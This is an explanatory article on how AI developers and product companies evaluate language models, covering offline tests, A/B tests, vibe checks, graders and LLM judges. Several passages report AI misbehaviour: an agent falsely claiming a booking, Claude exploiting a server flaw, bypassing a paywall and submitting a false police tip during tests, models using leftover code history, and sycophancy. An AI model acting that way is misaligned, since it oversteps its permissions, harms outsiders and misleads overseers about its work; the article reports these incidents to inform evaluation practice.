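# How AI Companies Evaluate Language Models in Practice: Offline Tests, Online Measurement and Informal Judgement

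## How a language model is tested before and after release

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, and then from further training in which people or other programs rate its answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Their developers test each new version before release and keep measuring it afterward. A much larger number of companies rent a model from one of these developers and build a product on it, such as a customer-service assistant or a tool that writes up a doctor's notes, and they also test before release and keep measuring afterward.

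An evaluation, or "eval", is any procedure for judging how well an AI system does what its makers want, though people often use "eval" to mean an automated test specifically. In offline evaluation, companies run the system on chosen or recorded inputs, and its answers do not reach real users. In online evaluation, they measure the system while real users rely on its answers. They can also try the system and form an impression, which practitioners call a vibe check. A vibe check has no fixed questions or scoring rule, but one of the largest developers still uses it as part of its release process.

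### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

A programmer tests ordinary software by writing down an input and the output it must produce. For example, a function that adds 20% tax must return £120 for a price of £100. If it passes this test today, it will pass tomorrow unless someone changes the code.

Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable. Anthropic gives an example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (an agent is a model that uses tools and acts over many steps). If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, so a customer who needed it three times would probably see it fail at least once.

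It can also be hard to decide what counts as a correct answer. A request for a condolence letter has many good replies, and comparing the output with a stored answer would reject nearly all of them. Even in tasks with firm rules, a test can reject a good answer. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's policy. The model found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the test marked it as a failure. Some qualities are hard to score at all. The team behind Google's NotebookLM wanted to know whether its AI-written podcasts were entertaining, but neither yes/no ratings nor rating scales worked, according to *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people who build products on language models.

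People can type anything into a language model, but a test written by hand covers only what its writer thought of. OpenAI acknowledges in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that staff must build a new test to measure a new kind of misbehaviour, and that they must first know which harm to look for. More testing helps, but even a large sample can miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing it.

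### Testing a model and testing a product

A company can learn what a model is able to do and still not know whether the product built on it serves the people who use it.

Developers usually evaluate the model itself with benchmarks, which are fixed, mostly public sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let anyone compare one model with another. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. Product evaluation also covers everything around the model, including its instructions, the tools it can use and the screen the user sees. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, illustrates the difference with an agent that cancels customers' orders. Its developers need to know whether it picks the right order and whether it waits for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. They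 can learn almost nothing about this from a high score on GPQA Diamond, because the benchmark doesn't involve the shop's systems.

The laboratories that train models generally evaluate them and publish the scores at launch, while the companies that build on those models evaluate the resulting products. Van der Maden and colleagues mostly interviewed people from the second group. One product in the study transcribes conversations between doctors and patients, and its makers must check that no error reverses a diagnosis. Another writes personalised mathematics stories for children, and its makers must weigh how engaging a story is against how well it teaches.

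The division isn't clean, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products and so need both kinds of evaluation. Anthropic began developing its coding tool, Claude Code, by making quick changes in response to feedback from employees and outside users. It later added automated tests, at first for narrow matters such as whether the tool was concise. Product builders also try out new models when choosing what to build on. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a new model in September 2026, included a comment from the makers of the coding agent Devin, who had run the model inside their own software and scored it on their internal benchmark.

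A product built on a language model can perform better or worse than the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, estimates how often the model alone would produce forbidden content. OpenAI expects a lower rate in actual use because other safeguards sit between the model and the user. Bad instructions or a broken tool can make the product worse. When a product fails, its makers often can't tell which part caused the failure. Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had collected plenty of evaluation data but still could not work out whether a failure came from the instructions, the system that looks up documents or the model itself.

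### The working vocabulary

Suppose the shop wants to test its order-cancelling agent before launch. Staff write a collection of tasks, called a test set. Each task has a customer's message, an invented account with some orders, and a definition of success. The test set need not be large. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks, drawn from real failures, a great start.

The agent then attempts each task, preferably several times, since results vary. A trace is the full record of one attempt, including every message, tool use and result. A grader turns the attempt into a score. The grader can be program code that checks the database to see whether the right order has gone, a person who reads the trace, or a second language model, called an LLM judge, that decides whether the reply was polite. A grader that reads only the final message can pass a failed attempt. Anthropic warns that an agent may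 say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

The software around the model, which supplies its instructions, tools and memory, is the harness. Anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together, and a new harness can change the score with the model left exactly as it was. (Confusingly, engineers also use "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs the tests.)

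A regression is a change that makes a system worse at something it used to do well. For example, a shop might rewrite its AI agent's instructions to make it friendlier, only for the agent to stop checking which order the customer means. To catch regressions, teams keep a set of tasks that the agent already handles and rerun them after every change. Anthropic advises that the agent should pass nearly all of these. Tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate, so that there is room to improve.

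Other terms describe testing in real use. In an A/B test, the shop randomly assigns customers to the old version or the new one and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The shop will probably compare something easy to count, such as the share of customers who click a thumbs-up. That share is a proxy metric, a stand-in for the satisfaction the shop cares about, and one can change without the other. Dogfooding means that a company's own staff use the product in their daily work. This is natural for a coding assistant, because the people who build it write code all day, but it would take some effort for an order-cancelling agent.

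### OpenAI's release process in May 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI tests routine updates to the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published it days after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o too eager to please. The company had released five major updates in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them into one candidate model, and then put the candidate through four kinds of check.

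OpenAI's offline evaluations used a broad range of datasets on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They should catch a loss of ability in any of these areas. The company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model, which nobody had yet measured.

Meanwhile, experienced staff who design the model's behaviour spent what OpenAI calls "significant time" talking to the candidate. The job called for taste as well as knowledge of the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models ought to behave. OpenAI lists this step as spot checks and expert testing, and says that staff informally call it "vibe checks". Its purpose was to catch problems that automated tests or A/B tests might miss.

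OpenAI describes its safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a model had to meet the company's safety bar before launch. Staff looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, but also tested its answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For the most capable models, they checked whether a release could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also used red teams, people who attack a model on purpose to find its weak points, for these checks and for risky new product features. OpenAI had some measures of deception and hallucination (confident false statements) too, but used them more to track progress than to delay a launch.

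OpenAI ran the A/B test after the safety checks, which was sensible because the test exposes real people to the candidate model. It gave the new model to a small number of users, then looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and patterns of use. These data could show whether people liked the model in conversations that no test writer had imagined, but they were less useful for finding out why.

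Some datasets covered personality and tone, and expert testers had opinions about them, but OpenAI had no formal rule that a bad result on either must stop a launch.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI promised in the same document to start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

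In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is limited evidence about the 2025 promise, because an agent that acts without permission is a security problem and a company might well delay it under the old rules. A model with an irritating or flattering manner would be a better test of the promise.

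The tests have changed more visibly. By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring sycophancy, the fault behind the withdrawn update, both offline and on live users. On the offline test, where lower scores are better, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 0.145 for the newest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. An *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further test sets that OpenAI added two months later, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

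OpenAI also tests models with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Staff take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, and delete the old model's last answer. The candidate model writes a new answer, and software checks it for faults. OpenAI developed the method on about 1.3 million conversations and applied it to GPT-5.5 before releasing that model in April 2026. This is still offline evaluation because no user sees the new answers, but the prompts come from real conversations rather than from test writers. The company keeps its hand-built tests for rare and severe harms because it doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

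More people outside the company now take part in the process. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, and it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations a few days before the wider public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on site, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

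Outside testing can change what a company ships. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such evaluation, of whether the model could help someone misuse biology. The testers got access on 26 October, three weeks before the launch. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in their test on evading biosecurity screening. After the testers told OpenAI, it supplied a new version that refused every request in that test.

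Use by the company's own staff has become a formal stage of testing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, that limited internal use of a new model had exposed faults its existing tests had missed, and that it had paused access. Four months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before entering the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During internal deployment, employees use the model in their work, and their observations inform the decision to release it.

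OpenAI can now replay a million recorded conversations through a model before any customer uses it, but it still wants people to work with the model for a while before it decides whether to release it. How do offline and online evaluation differ, and what can each detect that the other can't? Why do so many companies, including some with far fewer tests than OpenAI, still rely on people's impressions of a model?

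## What separates offline from online evaluation

Offline and online evaluation differ in whether anyone is relying on the system's answer. If the shop's order-cancelling agent picks the wrong order in an offline test, the customer and the order are made up, but after launch the same mistake leaves a real customer waiting for a parcel that never comes.

This difference usually comes with others. To classify an evaluation, it helps to ask who supplies the inputs, whether the answer reaches a user, whether anyone knows the correct answer, and whether the user can react.

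The company supplies the inputs in offline evaluation, while users supply them online. Offline, its staff write the inputs or pick them from old records, and can keep the same set for years so that scores stay comparable. Online, users may ask things the company didn't anticipate. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a customer who asks a support bot, "Can I return this if my dog chewed on the box?" when the bot's makers had prepared for ordinary questions about returns and delivery times.

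An evaluation is online if the model's answers reach users and offline if they don't. An agent's actions count as answers, so an evaluation in which an agent cancels a customer's real order is online even if the customer never reads the message about it.

Offline, the correct answer is often known because whoever wrote the task also defined success. Online, a shop may have no record of which order a customer meant. Anthropic writes that monitoring a live product provides "ground truth on how agents actually perform", but also that it "lacks ground truth for grading". The company can see what happened but has no answer key to grade it against. Some checks don't need an answer key. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that a company can check, both before and after launch, whether an output has the right format and cites its sources.

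In online evaluation, real customers respond to the agent's replies, whereas stored test messages stay the same however bad the replies are. A customer who gets a vague reply can rephrase the question, ask for a human or give up. Each reaction is evidence about the reply and changes what the agent has to deal with next.

### Two kinds of average

An offline score is an average over inputs that somebody chose:

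offline score = [g(x₁, y₁) + g(x₂, y₂) + … + g(xₙ, yₙ)] ÷ n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, each y is the system's answer to one of them, and g is the grader's score, perhaps 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

An online result is an average over people:

online result = [r(u₁, c₁) + r(u₂, c₂) + … + r(uₘ, cₘ)] ÷ m

Each u is a user, and c is the whole conversation between that user and the system. The outcome r is whatever the company records about the conversation, such as whether the user came back to complain.

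In an offline test, the company fixes the prompts in advance and gives every model the same ones, whereas in an A/B test or ordinary use, the user's messages depend partly on the model's earlier answers. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) builds its formal account of evaluation on this difference. Two models in an A/B test may therefore face different messages even when random assignment has given them very similar users. For example, a model that often asks clarifying questions will receive more clarifications. The A/B test can still show which model leaves people better off, but only the offline test compares the two on identical messages.

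The choice of inputs can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of coding requests and 60% of requests for advice, while model B succeeds on 84% and 75%. On a company test set that is 80% coding and 20% advice, A scores 84% and B about 82%. But if the company's users ask for advice 70% of the time and for coding help the other 30%, A succeeds on 69% of their requests and B on about 78%.

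| | Coding | Advice | Test set (80% coding) | Real users (30% coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| Model B | 84% | 75% | 82.2% | 77.7% |

A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84.0 on the test set and B scores 82.2, so the company would ship A. Among its users, however, A succeeds 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69.0% of the time and B succeeds 77.7% of the time. The graders made no mistakes, and both models are exactly as good at each kind of request as the test showed. The ranking changes because coding makes up 80% of the test set but only 30% of users' requests. A does better than B only if coding makes up more than five sevenths (about 71%) of requests.

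This error is easy to fix if the company notices it. It can weight its existing scores for coding and advice by how often users ask for each, without running new tests. But that only works if the advice questions in the test set are about as hard as the ones users ask. The mix of requests can also shift once the model changes, because people who get good advice may come back for more.

### Where the gap comes from

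Offline scores and online results disagree partly because they come from different mixes of requests. The system that users get may also differ from the one the company tested, the grading criteria may not match what users care about, and some effects take months to appear.

A hypothetical example that changes one thing at a time shows how these differences add up. The shop's agent scores 90% on its test set. On messages from real customers, with the same grader and test software, it scores 82%. The live version of the product scores 79% on those messages. The customers themselves would call only 70% of the conversations a success. Three months later, when they have learned how to phrase a request, that figure is 73%. The total gap is 17 points, from losses of 8, 3 and 9 points and a gain of 3.

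(The steps always add up to the whole gap, but the size of each can depend on the order. If a memory feature causes trouble only with real customers' messages, the trouble shows up in whichever of those two steps comes later.)

A test set can have the same share of refund questions as live traffic and still lack other features of live messages. O'Reilly's article describes customers who put two problems into one message, refer back to an earlier conversation or mix Spanish into their English.

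The system can differ between the test and the live product in its memory, its instructions or the hardware that runs it. A company may test a model on one type of chip and serve it on another, or use less precise arithmetic to save money, and the tiny numerical differences sometimes change the next word. Anthropic advises that the agent in the test should work roughly as it does in the live product. It also advises starting every attempt from a clean environment, because in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the code history that earlier attempts had left behind. These recommendations conflict when the product has a memory, because someone who has been a customer for two years doesn't start from a clean environment.

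The grader's preferences can differ from the user's even when the grader has plenty of help. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied a tool that writes research reports tailored to each user. Interviews with real users revealed problems with the tailoring that offline tests had missed. The researchers then checked whether LLM judges could have caught these problems. They gave four off-the-shelf models worked examples and definitions, and asked them to predict which outputs people had disliked. Each disliked output came with two liked ones, so a judge that always answered "liked" would have been right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that. A lot of engineering might improve the judges, but a team that relied on them as they were would have learned almost nothing about its users' satisfaction.

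Moving online brings the company closer to the user's view but doesn't remove this problem, because people also give thumbs-ups to flattery.

Usage also changes over time as people learn what a bot can't do, invent workarounds and find new uses for it, so the questions in the sixth month differ from those in the first. Long-term use can change the users themselves. A homework helper could get full marks for every answer and still leave a pupil worse at algebra after several months. Grading answers one at a time would not detect this, and neither would a two-week A/B test.

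### Chatbots that remember their users

A standard benchmark puts each question to a model that has no record of earlier conversations. ChatGPT, by contrast, stores notes about its user, and Gemini can draw on a person's search history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) argue in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* that tests that leave out this information misdescribe the chatbots people use.

Researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, divided evenly among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or college majors. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. For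 comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without a user account.

When asked for companies the user might like, the models without an account recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts. For all nine prompts, recommendations were more varied in people's accounts on each of three measures. On one MMLU question, different users received all four possible answers, including the three wrong ones.

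It was impractical to have people paste in a whole benchmark, so Wang and colleagues simulated users instead. They placed a stranger's old chat or an invented personal profile before each of 514 MMLU questions, for ten simulated users at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower with a simulated user than in any ordinary run. The spread in scores between users was comparable to the 3.7 points separating the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, where the top two were 0.6 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation can completely reorder such rankings.

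The recommendation result is convincing despite two problems with the study. About half of the people who began the survey dropped out (1,606 started and 800 finished), and 4 of the 32 usable chat links that the researchers checked contained earlier conversation, against the instructions. Neither problem could plausibly explain a fall from 93% to 35%. But different recommendations aren't necessarily worse. A restaurant tip should depend on where the person lives, and a chatbot that recommended Tesla to nearly everybody would be a poor adviser. The study shows that the memoryless test was a poor predictor of the answers users got, but not whether those users were better or worse off. The difference also may not be entirely due to memory, since a chat product has its own instructions and settings.

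The evidence is thinner for questions with a right answer. The researchers picked the four benchmark questions because the models' answers to them already varied without personalisation. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but the results can't be used to estimate how often personalisation makes answers to ordinary questions worse.

The claim that memory changes leaderboard rankings goes further than the data. A leaderboard compares average scores, so if memory lowered every model's average by two points, the order would stay the same even though individual users would see different scores. To show that the order changes, someone would have to test the competing models with the same simulated users. Gemini's lower scores are more relevant because its average did change. Even so, a stranger's unrelated chat placed before a question about blood pressure may work more like a distraction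 than like a memory.

"Field evaluation", as Wang and colleagues use the term, also has much in common with an offline test. The researchers chose the prompts, the participants had no particular need of the answers, and nobody asked a follow-up question. Fixing the prompts suits their purpose, because any difference must then come from the system and not from what people asked. But we learn much less about everyday use this way, and Wang and colleagues themselves say that field evaluations "still fall short of capturing authentic use".

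This argument applies to the common shortcut of testing without a loaded memory, not to all offline testing, since a company can load a memory before it runs the test. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include simulated users, and that companies give researchers anonymised or synthetic profiles to build them from. The simulation needs care, because the invented profiles tended to produce even more varied recommendations than real accounts did. It also makes only the system's behaviour more realistic, and doesn't help a judge assess the result. The research-report study suggests that a judge could read a perfectly realistic conversation and still not know whether the user liked it.

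If a general chatbot has a long memory, its score on tests run without that memory is a poor guide to what any particular person will see. This is much less of a problem for the shop's agent, which needs only the customer's message and order history, because testers can include both in the test.

### Hard cases

Several common methods have some features of each kind of evaluation.

| Method | Who supplies the inputs | Does the answer reach a user? | Is a correct answer known? | Can the user react? | Kind |
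|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the live product's past answers | Users | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Online |
| Replaying recorded prompts through a new model | Users, earlier | No | Rarely | No | Offline |
| Running a new model silently beside the old one | Users, live | No | Rarely | Only to the old model | Offline |
| Simulated users | Another model | No | Usually | In imitation | Offline |
| Staff use | Employees | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Online, with unusual users |
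| Public voting sites | Visitors | Yes, needed or not | Rarely | Yes | Online, for the site |
| Tests on the live internet | The company | No, but actions can reach outsiders | Often | There is no user | Offline |

Recorded conversations cause the most confusion because companies use them in both online and offline evaluation. A shop that samples last week's chats and has an LLM judge score them is doing online evaluation, because it is measuring answers that customers received and acted on. This is true even if the judge runs a week later on a computer with no connection to the shop. Replaying old chats through a new model, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, is offline because no user receives the new model's answers. Users wrote the prompts to the old model, so if that model was long-winded, many of the prompts will ask for something shorter.

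Engineers who build recommender systems, the software that picks the next film or product to show, use a method called off-policy evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) explains that it estimates how a system would do online from data that an earlier system collected. The estimate is still offline, since users never interact with the new system. In a simple version, the engineers find the occasions when the old system happened to show what the new one would have shown, and give those outcomes extra weight. This works when there are a few hundred films to choose from. But a language model can write a paragraph in so many ways that the new model will almost never produce the old one's exact answer, so there are hardly any recorded reactions to reweight.

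A silent run, which engineers often call shadow testing, gets closer to real use. The new model receives each live message at the same moment as the old one, often on the same hardware, and the company stores the new model's answers without showing them to anyone. This can reveal whether the new model is too slow or fails on messages that no test writer had thought of. But the customer's next message still responds to the old model's answer. Agents are harder to test this way because they take actions. A silent agent must only simulate cancelling an order, for example, because a real cancellation would affect the customer.

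Simulated users do reply to the new model. In τ²-bench, the benchmark behind the airline booking test described earlier, one language model plays the customer while the agent tries to help. *When Both Sides Adapt* treats this as a separate case among offline methods, because the agent and the simulator produce the prompts together, much as an agent and a real customer would. The prompts may still differ from those in a real conversation, since a simulated customer may answer five questions where a person would have left after two.

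Employees who rely on the company's coding tool for their own work are real users, so this practice, known as dogfooding, is online evaluation. If an employee types in a riddle just to see what happens, that is an informal judgement. Staff are unrepresentative users because they know how the product works, want it to succeed and mostly do one kind of job.

On a public voting site such as LMArena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Because visitors supply the inputs and can carry on the conversation after reading the answers, LMArena is not a fixed test, although O'Reilly's article lists it among benchmarks, next to MMLU, and companies quote its results that way.

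The site is best seen as an online evaluation of models within its own software, where it measures which ones its visitors prefer. A bank that wants to know how a model will treat its customers has different inputs and a different system.

### Tests on the live internet

An offline test can also do harm outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. In another, it submitted a sensitive form.

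Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms. On 18 July the model landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police form to send in a tip about someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

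This was still an offline evaluation, because the company set the task and no user was relying on the result. But an offline evaluation in this sense can still be connected to the outside world and affect people who aren't users. Those people are also badly placed to report a problem. A customer whose order disappears will complain to the shop, but the police had no reason to connect a spam tip with an AI company's test. Anthropic found the problem on 28 September, 72 days later.

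Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Other tests have gone worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that deliberately allowed internet access, in which 9 of 43 runs affected real people and organisations.

After the police tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders, but it widens the gap between the tested system and the one people use. An agent that books travel or fills in forms has to deal with websites that change, time out and ask for a password, and saved copies of websites do these things much less.

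## How an offline evaluation is built and how precise its score is

Suppose the shop wants its agent to issue refunds as well as cancel orders. The agent may refund up to £100 on anything delivered in the last 30 days, once it has checked who the customer is. Staff have a few hundred conversations from a small trial, and they want a test suite they can run after every change. They also need to know how much the score has to move before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

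### Finding the failures

Building an offline evaluation starts with reading traces. hamel.dev recommends gathering about 100 varied ones and having someone who knows the customers write a free-form note on whatever went wrong in each. That person should review at least the first 30 before an AI assistant suggests anything, because its guesses can bias them. They then group the notes into kinds of failure, count them, and keep reading until new traces show no new kinds. At the shop, the count might be 14 refunds that the agent promised but never paid, 9 customers who had to give their order number twice, and 3 refunds outside the 30 days.

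Some of these problems don't need a test. If the agent never mentions the returns address because nobody told it to, staff should just add a line to its instructions.

Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned feature before the agent can pass them, partly because two engineers can interpret the same specification differently. hamel.dev generally advises against this, arguing that nobody can predict how a language model will fail. Husain (2026), in *Case Study*, describes a Brazilian example that supports hamel.dev's view. A team at the education nonprofit Nova Escola wrote detailed grading criteria for its lesson planner before studying its failures. The planner never failed most of the criteria, so the team had labelled data it didn't need. hamel.dev does make an exception for firm rules, which narrows the disagreement. The shop can safely write a test for the £100 limit on the first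 day, but it should probably read some conversations before deciding what counts as a sympathetic reply.

A company with no traces can invent requests instead. hamel.dev suggests listing the ways requests differ, such as the type of problem, the customer's mood and whether the request is a follow-up, then writing 20 combinations by hand and having a model produce more. A company can use invented requests to find faults but not to measure how common they are.

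### Writing tasks that a good agent can pass

Anthropic's standard for a task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on every attempt. "Handle this refund well" doesn't meet this standard. A better task gives the agent a message from a customer whose kettle arrived broken, and an account showing one £40 kettle delivered 12 days ago. An attempt succeeds if the agent checked the customer's identity before paying, the database contains exactly one £40 refund on that order at the end, and the customer received a confirmation.

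The agent must be able to find out everything that the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, showed that if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader looks in only one folder, a correct script can fail. A reference solution, which is a known answer that passes all the graders, guards against this by proving that the task can be done. According to Anthropic, when a strong model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

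The suite also needs customers who should not get a refund, such as one whose kettle came 45 days ago. Otherwise an agent that refunds everybody would get full marks. Anthropic's staff had this problem when they tested web search in Claude. They had to include questions that call for a search, like the weather, and questions that don't, like who founded Apple, and they needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

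### Starting every attempt from the same place

For the shop, a clean start means a fresh copy of the database for every attempt, so that the second attempt doesn't begin with the kettle already refunded. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, tests a coding agent on a copy of a realistic project in a temporary folder. It records the project's initial state so that staff can see what the agent changed. It also runs each project before the agent starts, and rejects any that doesn't work. If several attempts share a machine and run out of memory, they will fail together because of the machine's limits.

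Long conversations are harder to repeat, since a simulated customer may say something different each time. Eve's *the eval harness behind our voice agent* describes a way around this. When a law firm complains that Eve's telephone agent sounds robotic, an AI engineering agent finds the call and staff confirm the failure. Eve then freezes the call just before the bad reply and has each new version of the telephone agent produce only the next turn. Eve says this replay costs a tenth as much as a full simulated call and runs thirty times faster. It is a good test of whether a particular bug is fixed, but it can't detect a fault that builds up over several turns. The new version also might never have reached that point in the call, because the old version produced the earlier turns.

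### Code, people and models as graders

| Grader | Suits | Typical mistake | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Amounts, dates, what the database contains | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form | Very low per run |
| Person | Judgement calls and new kinds of failure | Tires, or disagrees with a colleague | High, and slow |
| LLM judge | Tone, clarity, whether a reply follows the policy | Prefers style to substance | Moderate, plus the human labels needed to check it |

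Anthropic and hamel.dev both advise using code wherever a rule can decide whether the agent passed. For the shop, code can check the refund, and an LLM judge can decide whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. Anthropic warns against using code to check that the agent followed a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody expected. The identity check is a sensible exception, because issuing a refund before checking the customer's identity is dangerous even if the customer turns out to be genuine.

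Automated tests can also pass work that a person would send back. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review of code that AI agents had written for existing software projects. Reviewers examined 15 submissions and estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each one acceptable to the project. Those that passed all the human-written tests would still need 26 minutes on average, and none would need less than 15. Agents have become much better since then, so these times are out of date. But the tests checked only whether the code did its main job, and maintainers care about more than that.

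Companies also have to choose between partial credit and pass/fail scoring. Anthropic favours partial credit, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund is better than one that fails at once. hamel.dev recommends pass/fail over a scale from 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose scores in the middle. The shop can combine the two approaches by giving each task several pass/fail checks. It should be careful with the single figure that managers will want, because the share of attempts that pass every check falls as staff add checks. If each of five independent checks passes 95% of the time, only 77% of attempts pass all five.

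### Checking an LLM judge against people

To find out whether a judge can tell a clear refusal from a confusing one, someone has to label examples by hand. The site hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 for each kind of failure, split into three groups. Between 10% and 20% can go into the judge's instructions as examples, and another 40% to 45% are for improving those instructions. Staff keep the rest for one final test, because adjusting the judge after seeing its mistakes improves it on those examples but not necessarily on new ones.

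How often the judge agrees with the person can be a badly misleading measure of how well the judge works. *Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar on Evals*, a set of podcast notes, gives the example of a failure that occurs in 10% of traces. A judge that always answers "pass" would agree with the human labels 90% of the time but never catch the failure.

It is better to calculate two rates. As in a medical test, "positive" here means that the fault is present:

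true positive rate = failures the judge catches ÷ all failures

false positive rate = good outputs the judge flags ÷ all good outputs

In hamel.dev's example, the judge catches 80% of failures (8 of 10) and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs (5 of 100). If the shop runs this judge on 1,000 conversations of which 100 are bad, it will flag 80 bad ones and 45 good ones. But if only 20 are bad, it will flag 16 bad ones and 49 good ones, so three quarters of its flags will be wrong.

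Once the shop knows the two rates, it can work back from the share of conversations flagged to the share that are really bad:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the first batch, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is correct. But the rates in this formula are estimates and can be imprecise. A final test set might contain 40 good outputs, and two false alarms among them would give a false alarm rate of 5%. The true rate could plausibly be anything from about 1% to 17%. With the same share of conversations flagged, a true rate of 1% would imply that 14.6% of conversations are bad, and a rate of 10% would imply only 3.6%. A judge checked on this many labels is useful for picking out conversations for staff to read, but much less useful for estimating how many are bad.

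Published figures for judges are mostly plain agreement rates, and they often come from companies that sell related products. Label Studio, which makes labelling software, describes a judge that Netflix built to score synopses of its shows. After calibration on 100 to 200 expert labels, the judge agreed with creative writers more than 85% of the time. But if the writers had rated 85% of the synopses as good, a judge that approved every one would also have scored 85%. *Ground Truth Is the Spec* cites the evaluation company Snorkel AI, whose off-the-shelf judges agreed with experts on 70–75% of business tasks before calibration and 88–90% after.

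Judges also have systematic preferences. *Ground Truth Is the Spec* summarises SOS-Bench, a large study presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, which found that judges' preferences did not correlate with measures of safety, knowledge or instruction-following. The judges rated stylish answers above correct ones and penalised unusual formatting more than factual errors. A judge comparing two answers may also favour the first one it reads, the longer one, or the one its own model wrote. Staff can test whether order matters by swapping the two answers and counting how many verdicts change.

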